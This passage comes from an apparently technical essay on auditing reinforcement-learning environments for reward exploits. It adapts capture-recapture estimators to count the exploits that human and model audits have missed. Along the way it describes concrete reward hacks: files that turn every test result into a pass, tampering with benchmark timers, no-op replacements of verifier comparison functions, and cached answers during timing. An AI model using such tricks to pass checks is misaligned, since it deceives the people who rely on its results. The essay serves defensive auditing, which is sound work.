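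Finding no exploits early in training is even weaker evidence that none exist. In a follow-up experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned a model on exploits as a cheaper substitute for reinforcement learning and tested it at eight points during training on exploit types it had not been trained on. At the first point, about 10,000 attempts produced only two exploits. Four types, which tended to be more complicated, didn't appear at the first three points, but the model used them in 44 per cent of attempts at the last point. The early exploits also looked accidental. For 35 of the 56 exploits at the third point, the model's written reasoning contained no words about cheating, so an audit that searched the reasoning for signs of intent would probably have missed them.

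A training run is therefore a truncated search, and this can make an overlap estimate useless. Suppose the human team from the earlier example has found 24 exploits, and the second auditor is a training run that settles on one. Chapman's formula gives a total of 24 if that exploit is on the humans' list and 49 if it isn't. These are the only possible estimates, whether the environment contains 50 exploits or 5,000. The estimate of 24 may well be more common, because people are also likely to notice an exploit that the model produces often and the verifier readily accepts.

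Combining several runs makes the list of exploits longer but may not add much variety. In the 24 main runs of the study by Lyu and colleagues, nine exploits took hold, from only four of the 14 patterns. It would be better to block each exploit that takes hold, train again from the same starting model, and combine the finds into one list. That list could still be compared with an audit of the original environment, provided the blocks didn't create new exploits.

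Sampling the model before training avoids the competition between exploits. *SimHack* (2026), a study of models trained on coding problems with deliberate loopholes, sampled 256 or 1,024 attempts at each problem before training. It labelled each attempt as an exploit, a correct solution or neither, and counted some failed attempts to cheat. This gives a fuller record than a list of the exploits that became common during training. But it can easily miss an exploit that appears once in 10,000 attempts, and training might later make that exploit common.

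## Deciding when two auditors have found the same exploit

An overlap estimate needs a rule for what counts as one exploit. Suppose a human auditor reports that the verifier relies on a file the model can edit, and an exploit-seeking model makes 40 successful attempts that edit this file. Depending on the rule, the two auditors have either one exploit in common or none. Published audits count exploits in at least four ways: by successful attempt, by exploitable task, by underlying flaw and by broad class of flaw.

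### Four units

The Terminal Wrench dataset from Bercovich and colleagues uses three of these units. It contains 3,632 successful attempts on 331 tasks, labeled with 11 categories of exploit.

The number of successful attempts is easy to count but mostly measures how often an auditor tried. The dataset has about 11 successful attempts per task, and some may repeat the same trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 1,495 and Claude Opus 4.6 made 1,119, but that doesn't mean Gemini found more exploits. Two auditors' attempts also can't overlap, because each attempt belongs to only one auditor.

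Exploitable tasks are a better unit for deciding which tasks to withdraw, and they are easy to match because each task has a name. But a task can have several exploits, as the virtual-display task has three. One exploit can also work on many tasks. All the KernelBench tasks use the same code to time programs, so, as Zhong and colleagues point out, a model that tampers with the timer can fake a speed-up on every task.

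The third unit is the underlying flaw that one repair would fix. It suits the developer best because she wants to know how many repairs she still has to make. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to work out why each exploit succeeded. Broad classes, such as "replaces a system program", need less investigation but group very different flaws together.

Papers also differ in what they call an "exploit". Zhong and colleagues use the word for a single successful attempt, while Zeng and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, use it for the mechanism that gets past the verifier.

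### The same attempts with three different totals

Even the number of exploitable tasks can be uncertain. Three papers from 2026 report the same 3,632 attempts, but they don't agree on how many environments those attempts exploited:

| Paper | Exploitable environments | From SETA | From the Terminal-Bench family | Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April | 331 | 241 | 90 | 14 of 89 |
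| Zhong and colleagues, June | 323 | 238 | 85 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 409 | 238 | 171 | 47 of 89 |

SETA is a large collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. Its count stayed the same between June and October, so the whole increase came from the Terminal-Bench family, whose count doubled.

Neither later paper explains the change, even in its appendices. Both describe the same three models working without access to the verifier's code, and both report 4,848 attempts that earned the reward, of which a judging model classed 75 per cent as exploits. New attempts therefore do not explain the change. Bercovich and colleagues had narrowed 395 candidate tasks to 331, but even all 395 would fall short of 409. The rule for counting an environment as exploitable may have changed, or one of the totals may be wrong.

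The totals for tasks searched also differ. Zhong and colleagues give 1,968 and the other two papers give 1,860, because 108 tasks appear in more than one collection and Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates only from the exploitable environments. Their 323 exploitable environments are therefore about 17 per cent of the distinct tasks, slightly more than the 16 per cent they report.

Depending on the paper, 15 or 53 per cent of Terminal-Bench 2.0 is exploitable, so it is better to compare a new audit with this one by task name than by total. Bercovich and colleagues also list 323, 321 and 313 tasks for the three models. These seem to be the tasks each model attempted, including some it failed to exploit, so they don't measure overlap between exploits found.

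### How the unit changes the overlap

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding model to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and build a working exploit. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, most of which affected either one task or every task in the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, a model can add a short file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every test result to a pass. This works on all 500 tasks, so it could count as one exploit or as 500.

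BenchJack's log would list this flaw on a single line, because it affects every task in the same way. Under its instructions, other flaws get one line per affected task, so a flaw in 499 of the 500 tasks would take 499 lines. Two auditors who compared logs like this could get a very misleading overlap.

Suppose 50 tasks share a test script, and two auditors both find a flaw in it that makes all 50 exploitable. The humans also find nine flaws that each affect one task. The model finds 11 flaws of this kind, three of which are also on the humans' list. The table applies the Lincoln–Petersen formula to these invented audits, with invented figures for attempts and classes as well:

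| What counts as one find | Humans | Model | Both | Estimated total | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A successful attempt | 40 | 150 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| An exploitable task | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A flaw, once for each task it affects | 59 | 61 | 53 | 68 | 1 |
| A flaw, counted once | 10 | 12 | 4 | 30 | 12 |
| A class of flaw | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

If we count each flaw once, 12 probably remain, but if we count each flaw once per task, only one seems to remain, because the flaw in the script supplies 50 of the 53 matches and makes both auditors look thorough. Counting once per task can also make the estimate too high. If the model had missed the flaw in the script, the estimated total would be 216 instead of 37.

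The estimate of 50 exploitable tasks is correct, since every task is exploitable. But it doesn't help a developer who plans to repair the test script and keep the tasks, because she would fix one flaw and still have the others.

Matching exploits by class fails partly because there are so few classes. BenchJack works through a list of eight, so no estimate could sensibly exceed eight, and two thorough auditors will probably find examples of nearly all of them. The categories in Terminal Wrench also overlap, with 6,447 labels on the 3,632 attempts. The largest category, for solutions that pass the tests without any real logic, covers 62 per cent of the attempts, and two finds in it may have almost nothing else in common.

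Even one exploit can be hard to classify. Wang and colleagues use the file that rewrites test results as their example of a failure to isolate the model from the verifier. But their summary table lists the main flaw of SWE-bench Verified as trusting untrusted output, and their detailed account of the exploit also cites gaps in the scoring logic. All three descriptions are reasonable, so two auditors could easily report the same exploit under different classes.

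### What counts as one repair

Counting flaws by the repairs that would close them is more reliable, but the count depends on how broad each repair is. A narrow repair can make one flaw look like several. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, includes some impossible tasks, where the model should report failure. Wang and colleagues found that a model could get full marks on these by reporting failure at once. A patch required it to take at least three other actions first, so the model waited before reporting failure, which still worked on 29 tasks. If two auditors had each reported one of these tricks, counting by repairs would suggest two different exploits, even though both work because the verifier doesn't require the model to explain why the task is impossible.

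This problem was common in their study. After one round of patches to all ten benchmarks, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack audited the patched versions, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four of them. In some of the others, the model and the verifier still ran in the same place, so a patch could block one way of tampering and leave another open.

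A broad repair causes the opposite problem. Zeng and colleagues moved the verifier into a separate container, an isolated workspace that the model can't change directly, and copied over only the files the verifier needed. They then gave Claude Opus 5 descriptions of the eight publicly reported Terminal-Bench exploits. The separation alone cut the model's attack success rate from 95 to 18 per cent, while up to 15 rounds of patching without it only cut the rate to 82 per cent. The eight exploits therefore count as nearly one flaw if the repair is a separate container, but as several if each repair protects one program.

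Neither count is wrong, but the developer has to use the same rule for both auditors' lists. The best solution is probably to make any planned broad repairs before the first audit starts, and then count each remaining flaw by the smallest repair that removes its cause.

### A matching procedure

Once both audits are finished, a developer can match the finds in four steps:

1. Reproduce each find on a clean copy of the environment, and confirm that it earns the reward without the intended work.
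2. Write down its cause, meaning what the verifier wrongly trusts or fails to check.
3. Write a repair for that cause, and test whether it also blocks the other auditor's find while still accepting honest solutions.
4. Give the evidence to a second judge, who groups the finds without knowing which auditor reported each one.

Most of these checks come from studies that used them to repair verifiers, so no one has measured how accurately they identify matching exploits.

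**Reproducing the finds.** Zeng and colleagues told their attacking model that an effect it couldn't trigger a second time was not a finding. This is a good rule, but a real exploit may fail on a single rerun. One of the KernelBench exploits returns a block of unused memory, which only sometimes still contains the correct answer. The developer should decide in advance how many reruns each find gets and accept any that works in at least one of them.

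The developer also has to remove honest solutions from the lists. The judge in the Terminal Wrench audit classed 48 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's rewarded attempts as honest solutions, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without this filtering, the models' lists would have contained very different shares of false finds. Zhong and colleagues manually checked the first 49 environments with a confirmed exploit and found no false ones. If those 49 were typical, up to about 6 per cent could still be false. The manual check also did not measure how many real exploits the judge wrongly classed as honest.

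Some cases are borderline. In the KernelBench tests, Zhong and colleagues raised the speed-up needed for a successful attack from 10 times to 12 times, which excluded a few programs that were less precise than the reference but arguably legitimate. A developer should decide how to count such cases before she sees how the decision affects the overlap.

A flaw noticed in the code is not yet a reward exploit. BenchJack's scan marks the flaws it finds as unverified. The tool then builds one working exploit for each benchmark, which doesn't need to use every flaw, so the 219 flaws are leads rather than confirmed exploits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some only make other attacks easier and may not be exploitable on their own.

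**Naming the cause.** Descriptions of what the model did are a poor basis for matching exploits. Zhong and colleagues, for example, describe the three exploits in the virtual-display task twice in the same paper. A figure lists fake packages, a fake process and a fake program, while the main text lists a fake program, overwritten test files and hard-coded output. A reader with only these descriptions could match the two fake programs, or could match the figure's fake program to the text's hard-coded output, since the fake program works by printing fixed text.

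Auditors may also combine several tricks in one report. BenchJack's exploit for FrontierSWE, a set of 17 long programming tasks, writes a winning score in advance, replaces the Python program, disables another tool and creates a file that switches off some of the checks. The developer should test each part alone, because any part that works by itself may be a separate exploit. Parts that only work together count as one.

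The developer can test every reported exploit against every repair. If the repairs for two exploits each block the other exploit too, the two probably have the same cause. If neither repair does, the exploits are probably different. If only one repair blocks both, one of the repairs may be too narrow or too broad, and the developer should recheck the causes before deciding.

Zeng and colleagues describe two similar attacks on a KernelBench task. The first gave correct answers during the correctness check and returned zeros while the verifier measured its speed. Checking every timed answer stopped it. The next attack calculated the correct answer once, stored it and returned it each time, which worked because the inputs never changed. Both attacks avoid the work during timing, but they count as two exploits because the first repair doesn't stop the second attack.

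The test is meaningless if the repair blocks everything. In one KernelBench run by Zhong and colleagues, the final verifier stopped every test attack but also rejected every honest solution until they relaxed it. By this test, all the attacks would have looked like one exploit. Rerunning old honest solutions helps catch such repairs but can miss a problem. Zeng and colleagues describe a repair that accepted all 11 stored solutions to a task but rejected a new one, because the repair no longer copied a file that the new solution needed.

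Writing so many repairs need not be expensive. Zeng and colleagues estimate that up to 15 rounds of attack and repair cost an average of $1.45 in model fees per Terminal-Bench task, not counting some of the judging and review.

The judge should not know which auditor reported each find, because the overlap he expects may influence how he matches them. He should see the causes and repair results in random order and in a uniform style, since the wording could reveal whether a person or a model wrote the report. He should group the finds from both lists together, which will also show any exploit that one auditor reported twice.

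But confirming that a find is real requires the full record. Bercovich and colleagues tested how well a model could distinguish exploits from honest solutions. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest solutions, the model caught 82 per cent of exploits when given the attacker's reasoning and 44 per cent when given only the actions and their results. It therefore makes sense to use separate judges to confirm finds and to match them.

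### What mistakes do to the estimate

The table shows how mistakes in matching change the estimate of 60 from the earlier example, and how the estimate changes when the developer removes false finds:

| Case | Humans | Model | Both | Estimated total | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lists | 24 | 30 | 12 | 60 | 18 |
| Three real matches overlooked | 24 | 30 | 9 | 80 | 35 |
| Three false matches added | 24 | 30 | 15 | 48 | 9 |
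| Four false finds removed from each list, none shared | 20 | 26 | 12 | 43 | 9 |
| Four shared false finds removed | 20 | 26 | 8 | 65 | 27 |

Overlooking three matches nearly doubles the estimated number of remaining exploits, from 18 to 35, because each overlooked match reduces the overlap and makes one exploit look like two, each found by only one auditor. Three false matches halve the estimate, from 18 to nine.

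False finds that only one auditor reported make the estimate too high. But if both auditors reported the same four false finds, the estimate is too low, and the correct total is 65. Shared false finds are more likely when both auditors are models and the same judge checks their work, since the judge may accept the same borderline solution from both.

Some pairs will remain doubtful even after careful checks. With nine clear matches and six doubtful ones, the estimate is 80 if the developer rejects all six and 48 if she accepts them all. That range is nearly as wide as the interval of 49 to 84 from chance alone, and searching for longer won't narrow it unless someone also resolves the doubtful pairs.

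## When some exploits are much easier to find than others

The estimate can be far too low if the same exploits are easy for both auditors to find, even when the auditors work separately and a developer matches their lists correctly.

### How large the error is

The size of the error depends on how much *catchability*, the probability that an auditor finds a given exploit, varies from one exploit to the next. Suppose two equally able auditors search an environment with N exploits, and exploit i has the same catchability, p_i, for both. If the average catchability is p, each list will contain about N × p exploits. Both auditors find exploit i with probability p_i², so the expected overlap is the sum of these squares. The average of the squares is p² plus the variance of catchability, which gives:

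expected overlap = N × (p² + variance) = N × p² × (1 + CV²)

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of catchability divided by its average. Putting this overlap into the Lincoln–Petersen formula gives:

estimate ≈ (N × p)² / [N × p² × (1 + CV²)] = N / (1 + CV²)

If all exploits are equally easy to find, CV is 0 and the estimate is right on average. With a CV of 0.5 the estimate is 80 per cent of the true total, with a CV of 1 it is half, and with a CV of 2 it is a fifth. If the auditors differ in which exploits they find easy, CV² is replaced by the product of their two CVs and the correlation between their chances of finding each exploit, so the error disappears when that correlation is zero.

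An invented environment shows how bad this can be. It has 20 easy exploits, which each auditor finds with probability 0.9, and 80 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.1. On average, two audits give these results:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits in the environment | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| On each auditor's list | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| On both lists | 16.2 | 0.8 | 17 |
| Different exploits found | 19.8 | 15.2 | 35 |
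| Missed by both | 0.2 | 64.8 | 65 |

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40. The formula with CV gives the same answer, because the average catchability is 0.26, the standard deviation is 0.32 and CV² is about 1.5. The developer would conclude that about five exploits remain, but the actual number is 65.

She can't detect the error from the interval either. Chapman's formula gives 39.5, and the logarithmic interval around it runs from about 36 to 50. If the environment had ten times as many exploits of each kind, the interval would be narrower relative to the estimate, but the estimate would still be about 40 per cent of the true number.

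### Four models of who finds what

Biologists have worked on this problem for decades. Otis, Burnham and colleagues (1978), in *Statistical Inference from Capture Data on Closed Animal Populations*, arranged the possibilities into a set of models that most later work still uses. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, restated four of them for software inspection, with inspectors in place of trapping days and defects in place of animals. The same translation works for auditors and exploits:

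| Model | What it allows to vary | Catchability of exploit i for auditor j |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | Nothing | p |
| Mt | The auditors' ability | p_j |
| Mh | How easy each exploit is to find | p_i |
| Mth | Both | p_i × p_j |

In the model names Mt and Mh, the t stands for time, because weather can make trapping better on some days than others, and the h stands for heterogeneity among the animals. Geer swaps the two in his column, using Mh for the model in which inspectors differ and Mt for the one in which faults differ. Anyone who chose an estimator by his labels would correct for differences among inspectors when they meant to correct for differences among faults, or vice versa.

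The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is based on the Mt model. Of the four models, Mth seems the most realistic, but it multiplies one number for the exploit by one for the auditor, so it assumes that a better auditor is better at finding every exploit. As Briand and colleagues point out, this leaves out inspectors who specialize in particular types of defect.

Otis and colleagues also modelled animals that learn to seek or avoid traps after their first capture. Briand and colleagues left those models out because inspectors have no natural order. Auditors who work separately on identical copies of an environment have no natural order either.

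Under Mh, every exploit has its own unknown catchability, so there are more unknowns than exploits. Otis and colleagues said that no completely satisfactory estimator existed for this model and advised biologists to design their studies so that catchability varied as little as possible. They had no estimator for Mth, in which catchability varies by both animal and trapping day. When they simulated six populations of this kind, the Mt estimate was too low in all six, by between 6 and 32 per cent.

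### Estimators for several audits

With three or more audits, a developer can count how many exploits exactly one auditor found (f1), exactly two found (f2), and so on. If f1 is large, the audits nearly missed many exploits, so they probably missed others entirely. The estimators below all use this idea. In each formula, S is the number of different exploits found and t is the number of audits.

The jackknife comes from Burnham and Overton's *Estimation of the size of a closed population when capture probabilities vary* (1978). It asks how many exploits the developer would have lost with one audit fewer. Leaving out one auditor loses the exploits that only she found, which is f1/t exploits on average. The jackknife uses this loss to project how many more exploits further audits would add:

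first order: N = S + [(t − 1)/t] × f1

second order: N = S + [(2t − 3)/t] × f1 − [(t − 2)²/(t(t − 1))] × f2

Higher orders also use f3, f4 and f5, and the order is chosen with a series of statistical tests. The jackknife needs no assumption about the distribution of catchability, but it assumes that the number of missed exploits shrinks in a regular way as audits accumulate. Its estimates are also capped because f1 can't exceed S. The first-order estimate is always less than twice the number of exploits already found, and the second-order estimate is always less than three times that number.

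Chao's estimator, from 1987, uses only the exploits that one or two auditors found:

N = S + [(t − 1)/t] × f1² / (2 × f2)

Briand and colleagues note that Chao designed the estimator for data in which most animals turn up only once or twice, so it is a natural choice for a few audits that each find a small share of the exploits. If no exploit has exactly two finders, a common variant avoids dividing by zero by replacing f1² with f1 × (f1 − 1) and f2 with f2 + 1. Like the jackknife formulas, Chao's estimator assumes that the auditors are about equally able.

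The sample-coverage estimator is meant for Mth, so the auditors can differ too. Coverage, C, is the share of all the catchability in the environment that belongs to exploits somebody has found. In the invented case, finding all 20 easy exploits would give a coverage of 69 per cent, although they are only a fifth of the total. The formulas are:

C = 1 − f1 / (total length of all the lists)

N = S/C + (f1/C) × γ²

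γ² = (S/C) × (shared finds, added up over every pair of auditors) / (products of list lengths, added up over every pair) − 1

The term γ² estimates CV², with any negative value set to zero. It compares S/C with the total implied by the pairwise overlaps, and the correction grows as that implied total falls further below S/C. In the invented environment, the lists from five audits have 130 entries in total, and about 26 exploits appear on only one list. Coverage is therefore 80 per cent and the first estimate is 66. The value of γ² is 0.66, so the correction adds another 22.

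The table compares these estimators on average results from the invented environment, which has 100 exploits:

| | Two audits | Three audits | Five audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different exploits found | 35 | 42 | 53 |
| M0 (all exploits equally easy) | 40 | 45 | 55 |
| Jackknife, first order | 44 | 55 | 74 |
| Jackknife, second order | 44 | 60 | 87 |
| Sample coverage | 63 | 67 | 88 |
| Chao | 40 | 61 | 99 |

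With two equally long lists, Chao's formula is the same as Lincoln–Petersen, so it does not correct for some exploits being easier to find than others. The coverage estimate's large apparent advantage with two audits is mostly luck. If an environment had 100 exploits and each auditor found each one with probability 0.5, the coverage formula would give 200, twice the true number. It becomes reasonable only with more lists.

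Some software leaves out the factor (t − 1)/t in Chao's formula. This hardly matters for a biologist with many trapping days, but with five audits it raises the estimate for the invented case from 99 to 110, which is above the true total.

A test on Edinburgh taxis, reanalysed by Otis and colleagues, shows how two of these estimators perform when the true number is known. The city had 420 taxis, and observers at changing places and times saw 283 of them over ten days. Of these, 142 appeared on only one day and 81 on two. The jackknife gave 471 taxis, 12 per cent too many, with a 95 per cent interval of 418 to 524 that just includes the true number. Chao's formula gives 395 from the same counts, 6 per cent too few.

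The jackknife was less reliable in the simulations by Otis and colleagues. In one, half of 400 animals had a catchability of 0.05, a quarter had 0.15 and a quarter had 0.5. After five trapping days, the estimate averaged 331, and the 95 per cent interval contained the true number in only 18 per cent of trials. In another, with catchabilities between 0.1 and 0.3, the estimate averaged 460. Because the jackknife estimate can be too low or too high, it is hard to report as a minimum or a maximum.

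On real data, where the total is unknown, estimates from different methods often vary widely. In *A Comparative Study of Enumeration Techniques for Free-Roaming Dogs in Rural Baramati*, the same survey gives 283 dogs under M0, 385 and 391 with Chao's estimators for Mh and Mth, and 437 with the jackknife. The spread is even wider in *Estimating Animal Abundance in Ground Beef Batches Assayed with Molecular Markers*, which uses genetic markers to estimate how many cattle went into a batch of beef. For a batch in which 298 animals were detected, the estimates range from 419 to 1,043.

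### Why Chao's figure is a lower bound

Chao's formula gives 99 from five audits of an environment with 100 exploits, which looks like a success. The reason is specific to this example. If an exploit has catchability p, then t equally able auditors have these chances:

- all of them miss it: (1 − p)^t
- exactly one finds it: t × p × (1 − p)^(t − 1)
- exactly two find it: [t(t − 1)/2] × p² × (1 − p)^(t − 2)

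Squaring the second expression, dividing by twice the third and multiplying by (t − 1)/t gives exactly the first. Chao's formula is therefore right on average when all exploits have the same catchability. When catchability varies, the expected counts give an estimate below the true number missed, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Exploits that are easier to find raise f2 out of proportion to the number of them that go unseen, and a larger f2 lowers the estimate.

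After three audits, about seven exploits were found by exactly two auditors, and five of those are easy ones that the other auditor missed. These five lower the estimate to 61. After five audits, nearly every easy exploit has been found by at least three auditors and no longer counts toward f1 or f2. Almost all the exploits still in those two counts are among the 80 hard ones, which all have the same catchability, so the formula is nearly exact.

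Chao's estimate would again be far too low if some exploits were even harder to find. Suppose the same environment had another 100 exploits, each with a catchability of 0.01, for a total of 200. Five audits would find about five of the new exploits, and the estimate would rise only from 99 to 121. Doubling the number of audits to ten would raise it to 127. A developer who saw the estimate change so little might reasonably think it had converged on the true total, when the audits had just run out of exploits of middling difficulty to find.

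Chao's figure is a lower bound only on average, so the estimate from a particular set of audits can be too high by chance. With five audits, only six exploits have exactly two finders. If that number were four or eight by chance and the other counts stayed the same, the estimate would be about 121 or 87. Matching mistakes can change the estimate more. If the developer overlooked three of those six matches, the estimate would nearly double, to more than 190. Chao's figure is therefore a reasonable minimum only if somebody has checked the lists carefully.

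### Different totals from the same data

A better formula can't solve this problem in general, even one that fits a curve to all the counts and uses it to estimate how many exploits no audit found. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models of how catchability varies can predict practically identical data from populations of very different sizes, so even a very large sample can't show which model is right.

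Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives worked examples. One uses five trapping occasions and two common distributions for catchability, the logit-normal and the beta. The table gives the percentage of captured animals that each predicts at each number of captures, and how many animals it implies nobody caught for every 100 that somebody did:

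| | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times | Never caught, per 100 caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 83 |
| Beta | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.6 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 156 |

The observable figures differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point, while the number missed nearly doubles. If these were exploits, a developer who had found 100 could not tell from the data whether the total was 183 or 256. Chao's formula gives 125 for both, which is a valid lower bound but well short of either total.

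Excluding exploits that are almost impossible to find doesn't fully solve the problem. In another of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5 per cent chance of capture during the study. Two different distributions of capture probabilities predict the same data from six occasions, yet one implies 15 missed animals for every 100 caught and the other implies 22.

Estimation is difficult because a few audits provide little information about the distribution of p, the probability that an audit finds a given exploit. The expected counts from t audits depend only on the averages of p, p², p³, up to p^t. Many distributions have the same t averages, or averages in the same proportions, but can differ greatly near zero, where the missed exploits are.

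Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, in *On identifiability in capture-recapture models*, replied that the total can be identified within the families of distributions that statisticians commonly use. Link accepts that this can be true within a family, but argues that an analyst rarely has grounds for choosing one family over another. His objection seems even stronger for exploits, since nobody has measured how their catchability is distributed across many environments. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, leave the distribution unspecified and show that, with the full likelihood, the estimated share of missed animals converges to the sharpest lower bound that the data allow, which may be tighter than Chao's.

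Another response is to leave the hardest-to-find exploits out of the estimate. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose counting only the individuals whose chance of appearing on at least one list exceeds some threshold. This helps because exploits that are very unlikely to be found make the full total hard to estimate, even if the developer knows the chance of finding each one. She could then count each exploit found as 1 divided by its chance, but an exploit with a 1 per cent chance would add 100 to her estimate if it was found and nothing if it wasn't. Johndrow and colleagues show that the expected squared error of this estimate is infinite if the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because too many of them are close to zero.

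The error is limited if every exploit's chance of being on at least one list is above some threshold. For 100 exploits, the typical error of this idealised estimate is at most 30 if the threshold is 10 per cent, and at most about 100 if it is 1 per cent. Real errors will be larger, since nobody knows the individual chances.

In the extended example with 200 exploits, each hard exploit has a 41 per cent chance of being found in five audits, and each very rare one has about a 5 per cent chance. If only exploits above a threshold of 10 per cent were counted, the number to estimate would be 100, and Chao's estimate of 121 would no longer be too low. But the exploits below the threshold still exist, and a long training run may reach them.

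### Grouping exploits by difficulty

A developer who can sort exploits into groups of similar difficulty can estimate each group separately and add the results. In the invented case, the two audits would each find about 18 easy exploits, with 16.2 in common, which gives an estimate of 20. They would each find 8 hard exploits, with 0.8 in common, which gives 80. The estimates add up to 100, the true total.

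But 0.8 is only an average. In about 45 per cent of cases the two auditors will find no hard exploits in common, which leaves the Lincoln–Petersen estimate for that group undefined. This is why Vander Wiel and Votta, as Geer reports, recommended groups large enough that each contains some faults found by more than one reviewer. Grouping shows the developer where she lacks evidence, but she still needs more auditing of the hard group to estimate how many exploits it contains.

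She also has to sort the exploits without knowing their catchability. One approach is to sort them by how many auditors found each one. Briand and colleagues describe two "filters" of this kind that Wohlin and colleagues proposed in 1995. The first separates defects found by more than a chosen percentage of inspectors from the rest, and the second separates defects found by exactly one inspector from the rest. In a test on a document with grammar and spelling errors, the first filter reduced the underestimate but did not remove it, and the second produced an overestimate. One problem is that the number of finders depends on luck as well as difficulty, so an easy exploit that most auditors happened to miss goes into the hard group.

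It is safer to use traits that don't depend on who found the exploit, such as which part of the verifier it attacks, how many steps it takes or whether it requires knowing the verifier's code. The developer should choose the traits before she sees the overlap, and she can't use many. Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell (2026) warn in *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* that sorting by several traits at once quickly leaves too few cases in each group. They use a regression-like method instead, but it draws on large lists of people, and an audit of one environment may produce only a few dozen exploits.

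Grouping only partly corrects the underestimate. Exploits in the same group can still differ in how easy they are to find, which makes each group's estimate too low, though usually by less than without grouping. If no auditor finds any exploit of a certain kind, that kind has no group and adds nothing to the estimated total.

### Exploits that blind auditors rarely find

Access to the verifier's code may create the widest differences in catchability of all. The October 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues provides the clearest figures. After the automated repairs, they had three models attack 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three blind and three source-aware attempts per task. The table converts their percentages into tasks that each model broke at least once:

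| Attacker | Blind | Source-aware |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 13 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 60 |

At least 73 of the repaired tasks were exploitable, and the best blind attacker broke 18. The total could be higher than 73, since another model or a fourth attempt might have broken more.

Suppose a developer had only the blind lists from GPT-5.6-Sol (13 tasks) and Opus 5 (18 tasks). For the Lincoln–Petersen estimate to be 73, the lists would have to share about three tasks (13 × 18 / 73 ≈ 3.2). If they shared nine, the estimate would be 26, and if they shared all 13 of Sol's tasks, it would be 18. The published totals don't show how many tasks the lists share.

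Opus 5's blind attempts show that some tasks were much easier than others for the same model. Of its 306 attempts, 37 succeeded, or about 12 per cent. If those successes had fallen at random across the 73 exploitable tasks, they would have reached about 31 different tasks, but they reached only 18. Opus 5 succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on those 18 tasks and in none of its attempts on the other 55 or more. Treating its three attempts at each task as three audits would still give too low an estimate. Chao's formula gives at most 39 exploitable tasks, however the 37 successes were divided among the 18 tasks.

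The KernelBench results are more extreme. After the repairs, neither Sol nor Opus 5 broke any of 53 tasks when blind, but Sol broke 48 and Opus 5 broke 47 when source-aware. Chapman's formula, applied to the two empty lists from the blind audits, gives an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero.

Blind attackers did much better before the repairs. Opus 5 broke 89 of the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks without seeing the verifier and all 102 when it could see it. The repairs mostly removed exploits that blind attackers could find and left many that they couldn't, so the gap between blind and sighted attackers grew. An overlap estimate from blind audits is therefore likely to be most misleading just after a round of repairs, when a developer most wants to know whether the work is finished.

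If one of these exploits depends on a detail of the verifier that a model could never guess during training, counting it would make the environment seem more dangerous than it is. A developer who wants to know what one model will learn in one run might reasonably leave such exploits out.

But it is hard to establish that a blind model would never find an exploit. In one Terminal-Bench task, a source-aware attacker replaced a function that the verifier used to compare results. The function came from NumPy, a widely used Python library, and the replacement did nothing, so wrong answers passed. A blind model wouldn't know that the verifier used this function, but many Python tests do, and a model that makes thousands of attempts could guess that replacing it might work. Verifiers can also leak such details in their feedback, as one did in the *Avalon-M1* run.

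The strongest reason to count these exploits comes from another experiment by Zeng and colleagues. They ran the repair loop on the 102 tasks twice, once with a source-aware attacker and once with a blind one, using the same weak model. Opus 5, a stronger model, then attacked both versions blind. It broke 18 tasks after the source-aware loop and 46 after the blind one. Opus 5 could therefore exploit, without reading the code, many of the flaws that the weak model could find only by reading it. Some of the difference may come from repairs that closed more than the exploit they targeted, but the difference is still large. An exploit that seems to need source access may only need a more capable attacker, and training is supposed to make the model more capable.

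Audits should probably count both kinds and report them separately, with "reachable blind" and "found only with source access" as two of the difficulty groups. At least two source-aware auditors should search the environment, because comparing one source-aware list with a blind list can't provide an estimate for the second group. If all 18 of Opus 5's blind finds were also on its source-aware list of 73, the formula would put the total at 73. But the overlap would only show that the source-aware search was thorough on tasks easy enough to break blind, not how many harder ones it had missed.

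## When auditors tend to find the same exploits

Even if every exploit were equally easy to find, two auditors could find many of the same ones because they learned from the same sources or followed the same instructions. Their findings have *positive dependence* when an exploit on one auditor's list is more likely than average to be on the other's. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate of how many exploits remain too low. Negative dependence has the opposite effect.

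### Where the dependence comes from

AI models are likely to show positive dependence because they learn from much of the same public text and code. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (Hirsch, Raab and colleagues, 2026) lists shared training data, similar architectures and tuning on human feedback among the reasons why models' answers may be correlated.

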